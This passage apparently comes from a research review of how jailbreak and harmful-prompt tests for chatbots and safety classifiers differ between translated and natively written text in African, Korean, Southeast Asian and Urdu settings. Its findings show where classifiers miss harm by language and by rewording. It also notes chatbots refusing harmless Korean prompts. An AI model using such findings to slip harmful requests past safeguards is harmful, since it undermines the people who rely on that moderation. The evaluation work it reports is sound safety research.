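In the African languages, the African setting raised the rate of harmful replies from 15.3% to 20.5%. Akinode and colleagues conclude that tests based only on translation systematically underestimate the risk in real use. The increase is consistent with the argument about carried-over English content, but most of the MSafeTemp results show the opposite direction.

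However, the African setting raised the rate even more in English, from 5.8% to 17.0%. The gap between English and the African languages therefore shrank from 9.5 points with Western prompts to 3.5 points with African ones.

The gap between Western prompts in English and African prompts in African languages is 14.7 points (5.8% versus 20.5%). This is closer to the difference typical users in the two places would experience, and on that measure the translated test does understate the gap. But most of the rise also appears when only the setting changes and the language stays English, so a developer who trained the chatbot on more Yoruba text might not fix much of it.

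It is also unclear whether the African setting itself made the prompts harder to refuse. The original prompts contain few names, and Akinode and colleagues say the adapted ones are typically richer and not directly equivalent. Extra detail can make a request more believable or its purpose less obvious. Deflected replies rose from 1.8% to 7.0% even in English, where the chatbots presumably had no trouble with the language. Some adapted prompts may have been vaguer, or easier to answer without doing harm.

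The grading adds more uncertainty. On a sample of 1,500 replies, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label of three native speakers about 65% of the time. Agreement was 80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. Errors this frequent could produce a five-point difference if they were more common for one set of prompts than the other.

TukaBench also has 343 prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English about subjects missing from JailbreakBench, such as local government and regional conflicts. These prompts led to harmful replies about as often as the adapted ones did. But Akinode and colleagues had discarded prompts that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, so this set is harder partly because of how they selected it.

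### American and Korean settings

*ROK-FORTRESS* uses professional translators and a larger set of prompts to separate language from setting. Its 1,235 tasks concern national security and public safety. Of these, 670 refer to particular institutions, places or people, and each has four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or Korean setting. The translators replaced American references with comparable Korean ones and kept the intent the same. The other 565 tasks have no local references and have only two versions, one in English and one in Korean.

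The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 using up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content, giving more weight to more dangerous information. A refusal scored 0. Three language models voted on the answer to each question.

Across 14 chatbots, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. All 14 chatbots scored lower with the Korean setting when the text was in English, and 11 did when it was in Korean.

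The researchers also asked whether the effect of language depends on the setting. Their measure is

interaction = (English, US − Korean, US) − (English, Korea − Korean, Korea),

where each term is a harm score. A positive value means that the Korean language lowers the score less when the setting is Korean too. It was positive for 10 of the 14 chatbots, but after a correction for multiple tests it was significant for only two, K-EXAONE (7.7 points) and Kanana 2 (7.0). For those two, a language gap measured on translated American prompts would not hold for Korean ones. The others show no clear sign of this problem.

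### Prompts that lose their force in translation

The lower scores in Korean need an explanation, since many earlier studies found chatbots less safe outside English. One likely cause is that testers tried the English prompts on mostly American chatbots and revised them until they worked. Such prompts may depend on their exact wording, pace or cultural details, all of which translation changes. Nobody revised the Korean versions in the same way, so the translated set is then easier for the chatbot, even if every translation is correct.

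To check this, the researchers reduced every task to a plain request of one or two sentences. The average difference between the languages shrank from about 10 points to 0.9. For the five openly available chatbots made outside Korea, the difference reversed. They had scored 13.7 points lower in Korean on the refined prompts, but they complied with plain requests 6.0 points more often in Korean than in English. The 13.7 is a difference in severity scores and the 6.0 is a difference in the share of requests answered, so their sizes are not comparable, but the reversal is strong evidence that refinement distorted the original comparison.

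The five closed chatbots, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead had lower rates in Korean on both kinds of prompt, by 4.0 and 4.5 points. Some of this difference may come from general caution in Korean, because the chatbots also refused harmless prompts more often, in some cases about twice as often as in English.

Rewording does not always weaken a prompt. In MSafeTemp, paraphrases of the translated WildGuardMix templates led to more harmful replies than the direct translations for all seven chatbots tested, by up to 3.7 points. Rewording probably weakens prompts most when testers have tuned the English versions closely to particular models. Testers could check for this effect by including English paraphrases. If paraphrasing lowers the success rate as much as translation does, the change of language is probably not the cause.

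How the prompts were written could also explain why the studies disagree about local settings. *ROK-FORTRESS* cites two projects, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, that found Korean-adapted prompts more successful than their comparison prompts. Both projects did more than replace the names in existing prompts. CAGE used a language model to write adapted prompts, and KSAFE-MM added images and new requests about Korean history and society. New local scenarios may matter more than new names, but these projects differ from *ROK-FORTRESS* in too many other ways to be sure.

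### Signals inside small chatbots

The fourth project, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examines what happens inside a chatbot before it replies. Its dataset, LoDNA, is built from English questions that a chatbot should decline to answer. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations to make a literal version of each question. They then rewrote it to suit local usage, changing phrasing and idioms as well as cultural references, so comparing the two versions measures the effects of style and content together.

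A chatbot represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r_en, is the direction in which harmful English prompts differ from harmless ones, and earlier work had linked this direction to refusal. They calculated the same difference, r_L, in each other language and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

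retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%.

A value of 100% means the signal is as strong as in English, 0% means it is absent, and a negative value means it points the other way.

The researchers report this share for versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of chatbot and language, and about 27% in the other, Llama in Swahili. The literal prompts retained more of the English signal than the localised ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, which is consistent with the argument about English content. But the two never differed by more than 3.2 percentage points, because changing the language had already removed nearly all of the signal.

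The chatbots' likely replies show no consistent difference either. The average probability of a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. The chatbots often repeated themselves, switched languages or produced garbled text, so these low figures do not mean that they helped with almost every harmful request. The researchers acknowledge that developers had not trained these models for safety in African languages. LoDNA is therefore a weak guide to multilingual classifiers, which developers have usually trained on harmful examples in at least some of the languages they cover.

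### What carries over to classifiers

A chatbot with no information about a Korean institution cannot give much harmful detail about it, which lowers the harm score. The same gap may cause a classifier to miss a dangerous prompt, which lowers recall. Among replies that were not refusals, 12 of the 14 chatbots in *ROK-FORTRESS* still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean. Missing local knowledge could be part of the reason. If it is, the same localised prompts could draw less harmful replies from a chatbot but be harder for a classifier to detect.

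A classifier that doesn't understand a prompt can't deflect. It still produces a score, which may fall on either side of the threshold. The rise in deflected replies in African languages is a reason to suspect that small classifiers will also misunderstand some prompts, but it doesn't show whether they will miss more harm or raise more false alarms.

The problem of refined prompts carries over to classifiers if developers chose the English prompts because a classifier missed them. Any rewording, including translation, is then likely to raise that classifier's recall. The problem is less certain to carry over if developers refined the prompts against a chatbot, because wording that persuades a chatbot to comply does not necessarily fool a classifier and might even make the prompt look more suspicious.

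The MSafeTemp method would work better on classifiers than on chatbots. A classifier scores the prompt itself, so there is no reply to grade, and small changes in the score are visible even when the verdict stays the same. A tester could score the same template with several American, generic and local names. If the score changes as much between two generic names as between a generic and a local one, local content has no special effect. The tester also needs harmless prompts with the same names, to detect a classifier that flags every mention of a local militant group.

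Detecting stereotypes is closer to a classifier's job than answering harmful requests is, and there too, matching the language to the content does not reliably help. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested four language models on stereotypes from American, Dutch and Chinese contexts, prompting them in all three languages. For the Dutch and Chinese contexts, models did significantly better with prompts in the local language than in English in 4 of 8 cases. But in 9 of 12 combinations of model and context, the best results came from a language that did not match the context. All four models recognised American stereotypes better with Dutch prompts than with English ones.

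The paper suggests that English prompts may have triggered the models' safety training, causing them to avoid the task. A classifier that can only output a label should not have this problem. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that American content in English is always the easiest case.

Replacing only the names will probably have a small average effect on a classifier's recall, since it had little effect on chatbots when the requests were matched. New scenarios and kinds of harm are more likely to expose a weakness, because the classifier has to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form. The chatbot studies don't measure how large that weakness is in classifiers, so classifier results on local topics, such as those of Tasawong and colleagues, are better evidence.

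## Scoring the same classifiers on translated and native test sets

Chatbot results are only indirect evidence of how a classifier will handle native text. A few studies have tested this directly by running the same classifiers on test sets from different sources. The most detailed is SEA-SafeguardBench, a Southeast Asian benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues. It covers Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and every prompt in these languages has an English version.

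### Three kinds of text in one benchmark

To build the general subset, the researchers took 200 prompts, with their replies, from each of three English sets (JailbreakBench, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix), ran them through Google's translation system and had native speakers edit every one. The editors had to keep the meaning but could make the wording ruder where that sounded more natural. The ruder wording should counteract machine translation's tendency to soften text, but it could also make some translations blunter than the English originals, and so easier for classifiers to catch.

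Native speakers wrote the second subset, which the researchers call "in the wild", although it is commissioned text. The writers proposed 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, foods and public figures. For each topic they wrote a harmless and a harmful prompt, in both English and their own language. The English versions are therefore full of local content too, so the two versions differ in language but not in subject. The guidelines didn't tell writers which version to write first, so some of the local-language text may be the writer's own translation from English.

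The third subset covers local taboos. For each of the seven countries, the researchers listed 120 things that people should not do there and used templates to turn them into English requests, such as a request for an article encouraging the behaviour. They kept only the requests that a chatbot answered relevantly without refusing, which probably removed the most obviously harmful ones. Professionals then translated the requests and replies into the local languages. Four annotators labelled each item as safe, sensitive or harmful, and items without a clear majority were classed as sensitive.

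The main results cover 24 models. Nine are general language models that the researchers prompted to act as classifiers, 11 are purpose-built safety classifiers and four are commercial services.

### The language gap on translated and native prompts

Average AUPRC for prompts was lower in the local languages than in English by 5.7 points on the general subset, 6.1 on the natively written subset and 5.4 on the taboo subset. For replies, it was lower by 5.7 points on the general subset and 5.8 on the taboo subset. Native writing therefore barely changed the average gap between English and the local languages.

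Some languages differ from the average. The table shows the drop in AUPRC from English for each language, averaged over the 22 models for which the paper gives full results.

| Language | Fall on post-edited translations | Fall on natively written prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| Tamil | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Tagalog | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Malay | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Thai | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Vietnamese | 3.2 | 3.5 |
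| Indonesian | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The gap was about three points wider on the native set than on the translated set in Burmese and two points wider in Thai, but about two points narrower in Indonesian. The three hardest languages are the same in both columns. A developer who used the translated set to decide which languages needed the most work would have chosen correctly but underestimated the problem in Burmese, Tamil and Tagalog.

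Differences between classifiers were larger. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 3.5 points on the translations and 1.6 on the native prompts. X-Guard, a multilingual classifier, lost 3.3 points on the translations and 10.9 on the native prompts. The corresponding losses were 6.6 and 11.0 for Google's Model Armor, and 2.3 and 16.1 for the small general model Llama 3.2 3B. The translated test substantially understated the weakness of these last three.

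Comparing drops in points is also slightly misleading, because scores on the native prompts were already close to the maximum in English. They averaged 94.5, which is 5.5 points short of a perfect score, and the shortfall more than doubled to 11.6 in the local languages. On the translated prompts, the shortfall grew by less than half, from 12.1 to 17.5. By this measure, the change of language hurt performance more on the native prompts.

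The harmless prompts in the native subset are much easier than those in the general one, so the high scores do not show that classifiers find local content easy. At the usual thresholds, the 22 models wrongly flagged an average of 24% of the harmless English prompts in the general subset, but only 1.6% of those in the native subset. The general subset draws on test sets whose harmless prompts can resemble harmful ones. The native writers only had to write respectfully about the same subjects as the harmful prompts, and classifiers are unlikely to flag a polite question about a festival. The native subset is therefore a weak test of false positives, though the false-positive rate still rose to 4.6% in the local languages.

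This difference in difficulty makes it risky to compare a native local test with an ordinary English one. The average score was 88.4 on native prompts in the local languages and 94.5 on English versions produced by the same writers. Comparing the local-language score only with the 87.9 on general English prompts would have hidden this gap.

### What the gap looks like at a fixed threshold

From English to the local languages, F1 at the usual thresholds fell by an average of 10.4 points on the general prompts and 12.3 points on the native prompts. Both drops are about twice as large as those in AUPRC, and the difference between translated and native text is again small.

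OpenAI's moderation service is an extreme case. On the native prompts, its AUPRC fell from 95.3 in English to 86.4 in the local languages, but its F1 fell much further, from 54.0 to 22.8. It wrongly flagged almost nothing in English or the local languages, so these figures imply that it caught about 38% of the harmful prompts in English and 14% in the local languages. It still scored most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, so a lower threshold for the local languages would recover much of the loss.

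The service flagged none of the harmful Burmese prompts in either subset, and a lower threshold would not help. Its AUPRC on the translated prompts was 58.3, which is no better than guessing because 58.2% of those prompts are harmful. On the native prompts, half of which are harmful, it scored 60.3. Whether a test set is translated or native makes little difference when a classifier can barely recognize harmful text in that language.

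### Why scores collapsed on local taboos

AUPRC fell by about 36 points on the taboo prompts in both English and the local languages, so language can't be the main cause. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the drop to the classifiers' lack of knowledge of local norms, but the mix of labels changed along with the content.

Harmful prompts make up 58% of the general prompts and 22% of the taboo prompts. Another 52% of the taboo prompts are sensitive, and 25% are safe. The main results count the sensitive prompts as safe. The paper also reports scores without them, and leaving them out raises the harmful share of the taboo prompts to 47%. The table shows average AUPRC for the same 22 models under each arrangement.

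| Prompts | Share harmful | English | Local languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 58% | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| Taboo, without sensitive prompts | 47% | 80.3 | 71.3 |
| Taboo, with sensitive prompts counted as safe | 22% | 50.9 | 45.5 |

Removing the sensitive prompts shrinks the fall from 36 points to 7 in English and 10 in the local languages. But it both raises the share of harmful prompts and takes away the prompts that are hardest to tell from harmful ones.

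A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. If its AUPRC is 80 when 47% of the prompts are harmful, it would be about 86 at 58% and about 60 at 22%, with no change in the classifier's ability to tell the two apart. The mix of labels alone would therefore account for about 26 points of the 36-point drop in English. The same calculation for the local languages gives about 79 at 58% and 47 at 22%, or 32 points of the 36-point drop. These are only estimates, because real scores don't follow exact bell curves and the harmful share ranges from 4% for Myanmar to 40% for the Philippines. They still suggest that most of the apparent drop occurs because AUPRC depends on the share of harmful prompts.

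Most of the remaining fall in English probably comes from the sensitive prompts. The 22 models flagged an average of 26% of the English prompts that counted as safe when the sensitive prompts were included, and 12% when they were left out. This means that the models flagged roughly a third of the sensitive prompts. It is debatable whether these flags are mistakes, because the annotators disagreed about many of the prompts. One example in the paper is criticism of Thailand's royal family, which some annotators considered safe and others did not.

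The replies give better evidence that local norms are difficult for classifiers. There the researchers counted sensitive items as harmful, so 39% of the taboo replies are "harmful", close to the 42% in the general subset. The mix of labels can therefore explain little of the 21-point fall in AUPRC in both English and the local languages. About 85% of those "harmful" replies are only sensitive. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 21 on the English taboo replies and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the safe ones, so it let most of the sensitive replies through. That is a serious problem for a developer who wants to block such replies, but may not be for one who considers them acceptable.

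The same doubt applies to some of the native prompts. One prompt was a request to mock a museum as creepy. Thai annotators labelled it harmful, but Llama Guard 3 8B passed it. The classifier's F1 on the English prompts about Thailand was 48.7, compared with more than 70 for every other country. Some of these misses may show that the classifier hasn't learned Thai norms, but others may reflect a different policy on what to block. A tester can tell these apart only by checking the label against the classifier's written policy.

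Adding an instruction to consider local norms, with the country's name, helped only one of three general models. AUPRC on the taboo prompts rose by 3.5 points in English and 7.3 in the local languages for Gemma-SEA-LION, which has had extra training on Southeast Asian text. It fell slightly for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Such an instruction can apparently help a model use knowledge it already has, but can't make up for missing knowledge.

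Without the sensitive prompts, the language gap on taboo content is 9.0 points, compared with 5.7 on the general prompts. Part of the difference again comes from the mix of labels, but local content written in English and then translated was, if anything, somewhat harder to recognise in translation than ordinary content.

### Raw machine translation against corrected and native text

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) added a third type of test data to the comparison, machine translation without human checking. They tested the same classifiers on SEALS, a version of WildGuardMix translated into Southeast Asian languages with Google Translate, and on SEA-SafeguardBench. The table shows AUPRC on prompts for the six existing classifiers that appear in both sets of results, with English first and the local languages second.

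| Classifier | SEALS (raw translation) | General subset (post-edited) | Native subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 98.6 / 94.3 | 85.0 / 82.8 | 97.2 / 95.3 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 97.9 / 93.6 | 86.0 / 82.5 | 98.0 / 96.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.8 / 81.8 | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.4 / 95.6 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral 8B | 97.3 / 80.8 | 93.8 / 88.3 | 98.9 / 95.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | 97.9 / 90.8 | 94.1 / 90.0 | 98.4 / 97.3 |
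| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 98.5 / 94.4 | 94.8 / 91.0 | 98.7 / 98.0 |
| Average gap | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

All six classifiers had their widest gap on the raw translations in SEALS. The gap was about half as wide on corrected translations and narrowest on native text. This pattern would be expected if translation errors lower scores and make the gap look larger than it is. High English scores can't explain the difference between SEALS and the native subset, since English scores were close to the maximum on both.

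PolyGuard and Llama Guard raise the SEALS average considerably, with gaps of 16.5 and 9.0 points. Without them, the average gaps on the three sets are about 5.0, 3.4 and 1.4 points, so the ranking stays the same. PolyGuard had the widest gap on all three sets, possibly because the 17 languages in its training data include only one of the seven Southeast Asian languages, Thai.

These figures do not prove that unchecked translation caused the extra loss, because the prompts also differ. SEALS comes entirely from WildGuardMix, which supplied only a third of the general subset. A better test would score the same SEALS prompts before and after native speakers corrected them. The six classifiers in this table are stronger than most of the 24 in the first study. Several of the weaker ones in that study lost more on native prompts than on corrected translations, so the small native gap in this table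 does not apply to every classifier.

The six classifiers ranked differently on the two translated sets. In the local languages, ShieldGemma 9B came fifth on the general subset but second on SEALS, while Llama Guard 3 8B fell from second to fifth. The rankings changed in the same way in English, where ShieldGemma 9B rose from last on the general prompts to first on SEALS and Llama Guard fell from third to last. The content or labels of the two sets must therefore favour different classifiers. When rankings change between a translated set and a native one, researchers should first check whether the English rankings change too.

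Scores from different papers can be hard to compare even when the test set is the same. The first study gives PolyGuard-Ministral an AUPRC of 87.5 on the English replies in the general subset and 81.5 on the local-language ones. *SEA-Guard*, from the same research group, reports 68.8 and 70.3 in its main results, with the local-language score now the higher of the two. It doesn't explain the change. Differences in software, prompts or how scores are extracted can evidently matter more than language, so a tester should rerun every classifier under one set-up.

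### Training on local content

The main purpose of the *SEA-Guard* work was to train classifiers on local content. Language models generated prompts about 53 kinds of Southeast Asian topic, in English and the local language, and assigned the labels. The final training set has 870,000 items per language. Native speakers checked a sample and judged about 80% of it to be high quality and 8% to be poor in both writing and labels.

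The largest of the three resulting classifiers, SEA-Guard-12B, scored 99.5 in English and 99.0 in the local languages on the native prompts. On the post-edited translations, which cover general content, it scored 93.6 in the local languages, compared with 91.0 for Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B. On the taboo prompts in the local languages, it scored 61.7, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B.

These results suggest that classifiers can learn local content without doing worse on translated tests. But the same researchers made the training data and the benchmark, using the same three labels and similar topics, so the gains might not be as large on independent native text. SEA-Guard's advantage on taboo prompts also disappears in English at the usual threshold. SEA-Guard-12B flagged 56% of the prompts that counted as safe and had an F1 score of 45.6, while Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B flagged 36% and scored 49.0.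 SEA-Guard's scores rank the prompts better, but a developer would have to choose a stricter threshold to benefit.

### Aya Red-teaming and three adapted or translated sets

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on MultiJail and XSafety, whose non-English prompts are mostly translations, and on Aya Red-teaming, which native speakers wrote. It also used RTP-LX, a set of toxic texts that professionals adapted for each language and supplemented with locally written ones. The scores below are F1 for harmful prompts, averaged over languages.

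| Classifier | MultiJail | XSafety | RTP-LX | Aya Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 93.7 | 64.5 | 87.0 | 95.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 65.0 | 86.3 | 93.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, with reasoning | 85.7 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 92.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, without reasoning | 81.0 | 56.9 | 78.2 | 91.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.0 | 40.8 | 47.0 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.6 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 70.0 |
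| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 | 72.1 | 35.3 | 66.5 | 71.0 |

Five of the seven entries score higher on the native set, Aya Red-teaming, than on MultiJail, and all seven score far higher on it than on XSafety. Native text was therefore not harder here, which suggests that translated tests do not always inflate classifiers' scores.

However, the sets differ in much more than provenance. The MultiJail average covers English, Arabic, Thai and Chinese, while the Aya average covers English, Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Thai may be harder for these classifiers than French or Spanish. English also makes up a quarter of the first average and a fifth of the second, so neither average measures performance in other languages alone. The summary results don't separate English from the rest, so they don't show the gap between English and the other languages for any of the four sets.

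XSafety was already difficult in English in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so its low scores in other languages may not be due to translation. The sets also differ in the kinds of harm they cover. RTP-LX contains toxic language, whereas the others mostly contain harmful requests. Nemotron did much better than Llama Guard 3 8B on RTP-LX (66.5 against 47.0) and worse on the other three, probably because the two classifiers apply different criteria for what to flag. The single RTP-LX score also combines the adapted and the locally written texts, so a tester would have to score those two parts separately, in the same language, to learn anything about provenance.

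F1 understates the differences. If a set contains only harmful prompts, precision is always 1 and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 of 80.9 on Aya Red-teaming would then correspond to a recall of about 68%, and its F1 of 40.8 on XSafety to about 26%.

However, the classifiers rank in almost the same order on MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, with only the last two swapped. The order on XSafety is nearly the same too. The translated sets would have been about as good as the native one for choosing between these classifiers. This may not hold for classifiers of similar quality, since the best and worst here are more than 20 points apart.

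Joshi and colleagues also trained two versions of their own classifier. They trained the first on an English training set machine-translated into eight languages. For the second, they had a language model adapt culturally specific examples to each target culture, still in English, before translating the set. The second version's F1 was 1.1 points higher on Aya Red-teaming, 0.8 higher on MultiJail and 3.0 higher on XSafety, but 0.5 lower on RTP-LX.

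The gain from localised training examples was larger on XSafety, which is mostly translated, than on the native set. The opposite would be expected if the examples mainly taught the classifier to recognise local harms. The adaptation may have helped simply by making the training data more varied. The adaptation was often shallow, since the language model sometimes returned the text unchanged or made only superficial changes. More thorough localisation might have a different effect.

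### Singlish prompts and their Tamil translations

The largest drop was on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, where the classifier WildGuard had an F1 of 78.89% on the Singlish text but only 2.32% on the Tamil text. An F1 this low means that WildGuard caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil items, unless nearly everything it flagged was harmless.

The set is local in content, but its Tamil text is translated from Singlish. The fall could therefore come from poor Tamil, from WildGuard's weakness in the language, or from both. Bad translation is unlikely to be the main cause, because Joshi and colleagues list WildGuard among the models without dedicated multilingual support, and a classifier that can't read Tamil will fail on good Tamil too. Translation may still have contributed, since Ge and colleagues found that Tamil was by far the weakest of their three target languages when they translated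 from Singlish.

The natively written Tamil prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench allow a partial check. Tasawong and colleagues did not test WildGuard, but they did test LionGuard-2, which comes from the group that made RabakBench. Its AUPRC fell from 96.7 on the English versions of the Singapore prompts to 56.7 on the Tamil ones, where guessing would give about 50. Llama Guard 3 8B's AUPRC fell only from 95.9 to 94.6 on the same prompts. Some classifiers can evidently handle native Tamil while others mostly fail on it, so a near-total failure on translated Tamil suggests a weakness in the classifier even if the translation is also poor.

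RabakBench also differs from a test of chatbot prompts in where its text comes from. Tasawong and colleagues point out that the text was taken from online forums and mostly resembles people talking to one another. A classifier's score on it is therefore a better guide to how well the classifier moderates posts than to how well it screens requests for help with a crime.

### The comparisons side by side

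Llama Guard 3 8B appears in most of these studies, so the table lists its scores across the test sets. AUPRC scores cannot be compared with F1 scores, and scores in different rows can be compared only where the last column marks them as comparable.

| Test set | Provenance | Classifier and measure | English | Local | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-SafeguardBench, general | Post-edited translation | Llama Guard 3 8B, AUPRC | 93.9 | 90.4 | The language gap on the same general content, plus any effect of translation |
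| SEA-SafeguardBench, native | Native speakers wrote both versions | Llama Guard 3 8B, AUPRC | 97.3 | 95.7 | The language gap on local content; its size can be set beside the row above, but the harmless prompts are easier |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, taboo | Written in English about local norms, then translated | Llama Guard 3 8B, AUPRC | 56.7 | 47.4 | The language gap on local norms; the low level comes largely from the mix of labels |
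| SEALS | Raw Google translation | Llama Guard 3 8B, AUPRC | 90.8 | 81.8 | The combined effect of language and unchecked translation |
| MultiJail | Human translation | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 | In the average | 78.0 | How classifiers rank on general harmful requests |
| XSafety | Proofread machine translation, mostly from Chinese | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 | In the average | 40.8 | How classifiers rank; the low level is probably not due to translation alone |
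| RTP-LX | Adapted texts and locally written ones | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 | In the average | 47.0 | How well a classifier recognises toxic language, with no separate result for local writing |
| Aya Red-teaming | Native text | Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 | In the average | 80.9 | How classifiers rank on native harmful prompts, but not the language gap or false alarms |
| RabakBench | Singlish text, translated into Tamil | WildGuard, F1 | 78.9 (Singlish) | 2.3 (Tamil) | That WildGuard fails on this Tamil text, but not how much of the failure comes from translation |

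## Translating native text into English as a check

A tester who has native text with no English version, such as real posts, can machine-translate it into English and have the same classifier score both versions. The topics, names and local disputes stay the same, and only the language and wording change. This avoids the main weakness of comparing separate native and English sets, which is that one set may be easier to classify.

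Translation errors can still affect the result, but they are now in the English text. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful Thai posts and would catch 90% if the same people had written them in natural English. If translation softens some posts and the classifier catches only 84% of the English versions, the measured gap is 4 points instead of 10. In an ordinary translated test, where English posts are translated into Thai, softening widens the gap.

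### Five language models on Urdu posts

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) prompted five general language models to label each of about 4,500 social media posts as hate, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English, with instructions not to soften them, and labelled its own translations.

Three of the six datasets are in Urdu script, one is in Urdu written with Latin letters, and one mixes Urdu with English. The sixth contains 1,000 English posts and served as a control. The table shows percentages of all non-English posts.

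| Model | Label changed | Flagged in English but passed in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6 | 9.9 |

In only a minority of the changes did a model label a post harmful in English but not in the original. GPT-4o changed 18.0% of its labels, but only 2.4% of posts went from normal in the original to hate or offensive in English. The other 15.6% either moved between hate and offensive, which would make no difference for a classifier with a single "harmful" label, or went from hate or offensive in the original to normal in English.

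For every model, labels changed least often on the Latin-script and mixed posts. These make up about two-fifths of the total, so the averages understate how often labels changed for posts in Urdu script. The English control adds little, because its rate had to be 0% with nothing to translate. Paraphrasing the English posts would have shown how often rewording alone changes the models' labels.

The two small models changed their labels almost twice as often as the others. They may be worse at recognising hate in Urdu or worse at translating, and the design can't separate the two. None of the five is a current model or a purpose-built safety classifier.

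### Why a disagreement is not yet a miss

Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the posts in the last column "missed in Urdu". To know whether the classifier does worse in Urdu, a tester also needs to count the posts flagged in Urdu but not in English translation, and check both groups against human labels. Here is an invented result for 1,000 posts, half of them harmful.

| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
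|---|---|---|
| Flagged only in English | 25 | 15 |
| Flagged only in Urdu | 45 | 15 |

The classifier flagged 40 of the 1,000 posts only in English, so the "missed in Urdu" rate is 4%. But 15 of those 40 posts are harmless, and overall the classifier caught 20 more harmful posts in Urdu than in English. Its recall is 4 points higher in Urdu, and its false-positive rate is the same in both languages.

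The Urdu study reports no figures for the opposite disagreement, where a model labels the original hate or offensive but the English translation normal. One of its diagrams shows that this happened often, especially with the two small models. Those models may therefore have missed as much harmful text in English as in Urdu, or more.

Comparing a classifier's results in two languages also can't reveal harm that it misses in both. All five models passed 1,216 posts in the original language that the datasets' annotators had labelled as hate, about a quarter of all the posts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues have not yet reviewed these posts by hand, and some of the labels may be wrong. They mention one post that defended a religious minority, and the labels in the mixed-language set originally described emotions rather than harm.

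An older study shows how human labels can change the interpretation of translation checks. *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, by Roy, Suresh and colleagues, ran Perspective on Wikipedia discussion comments in five languages and on their English translations. Of 3,296 Russian comments that Perspective did not flag, it flagged 636 after translation into English. In Portuguese, 38.4% of the comments went from toxic to non-toxic.

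These figures may partly reflect Perspective's errors in the original languages, rather than harm that translation added to the Russian comments or removed from the Portuguese ones. Perspective had caught only 38% of the comments that people labelled toxic in the original Russian, so many of the new flags may have been correct. In the original Portuguese it caught 98.5%, but only about a third of its flags were right, so many of the comments that were no longer flagged in English had probably been false alarms.

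### How much depends on the translator

Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated their test on 125 posts with two independent translation systems, NLLB and Google. The table shows the percentage of labels that differed between the original and each English version.

| Model | Model's own translation | NLLB | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 24.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 12.0 |
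| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8 | 24.0 | 15.2 |

For GPT-4o, using NLLB instead of Google doubled the rate. The models gave the NLLB and Google versions of a post the same label 76.8% to 86.4% of the time, so switching between the two English translations changed 14% to 23% of the labels, about as many as replacing the original with English did.

GPT-4o flagged 2.4% of posts only in English when Google translated them and 5.6% when NLLB did. These are three and seven posts, too few to tell which translator gives the better estimate.

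The researchers conclude that letting models translate their own input did not substantially inflate the main results. That conclusion is reasonable for the three large models, since Google's translations gave similar rates. They could not repeat the test on Qwen and Llama, whose own translations are most in doubt, because the providers had withdrawn access.

Harm labels for chatbot replies can also change after translation. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, GPT-4o labeled replies in lower-resource languages and then their NLLB translations. The two labels agreed for 72.4% to 94.7% of the replies, depending on the language and experiment. For Igbo and Swahili, the researchers added a translation from Microsoft's Azure service, and all three labels agreed for only 60.3% to 85.5% of the replies. Posts full of slang might well produce more disagreement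 than these model-written replies.

### Classifying directly or translating first

A developer can also use translation in the product itself, translating every message into English before classifying it. *Translate, then Detect*, from the 2025 machine translation conference WMT, compares this approach with classifying the original text. It uses ten public datasets of human-written text in 17 languages, with toxicity labels from human annotators. They range in size from 500 Hebrew items to 21,000 Portuguese ones.

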